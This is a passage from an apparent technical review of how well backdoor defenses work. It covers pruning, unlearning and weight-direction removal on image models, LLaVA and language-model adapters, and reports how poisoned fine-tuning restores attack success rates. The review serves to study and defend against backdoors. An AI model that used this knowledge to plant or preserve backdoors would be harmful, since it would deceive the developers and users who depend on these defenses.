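Pruning did slightly better in the same test, but not consistently. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, retraining brought the average ASR back to 83.9%. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, retraining raised the pruned model's ASR for Blended from 0.29% to 0.82%, below the never-poisoned model's 2.77%. With FST, the ASR for the same attack returned to 99.90%, so the test could clearly detect a surviving backdoor. But for BadNets at the same poisoning rate, the pruned model's ASR returned to 87.11%. Min and colleagues chose the pruning threshold partly by looking at the ASR. A defender who pruned more might leave less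 of the backdoor but lose more accuracy.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares defenses on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-pruning or Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, as few as 50 poisoned examples made the ASR high again. It rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes directions from the weights. Without a never-poisoned model as a baseline, the comparison can only rank the defenses, not show that OrthoPurify removes the backdoor completely.

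Removing a direction from the weights doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a defense of this kind for low-rank adapters in language models. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the repaired model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%, while the original base model's stayed at 0%. In a second test, with phishing text, the repaired model again reached 100%, compared with 25% for the base model.

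Only one of these comparisons includes a clean unlearning method, RNP. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports re-activation tests on RNP, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, BTI-DBF and SAU. Only the paper's own method, BI-BAU, came close to the idealized form of unlearning used as the reference, so RNP fell short even though it prunes filters outright.

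None of these studies tested Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD) or Unlearn and Relearn (ULRL). There is reason to expect some of the backdoor to survive both, since TSBD's ASR rises again during fine-tuning on clean images and ULRL, like FST, resets weights only in the last layer. But ULRL's penalty differs in form from FST's, and TSBD zeroes weights throughout the network, so it is still unknown how quickly the backdoor would return after either defense.
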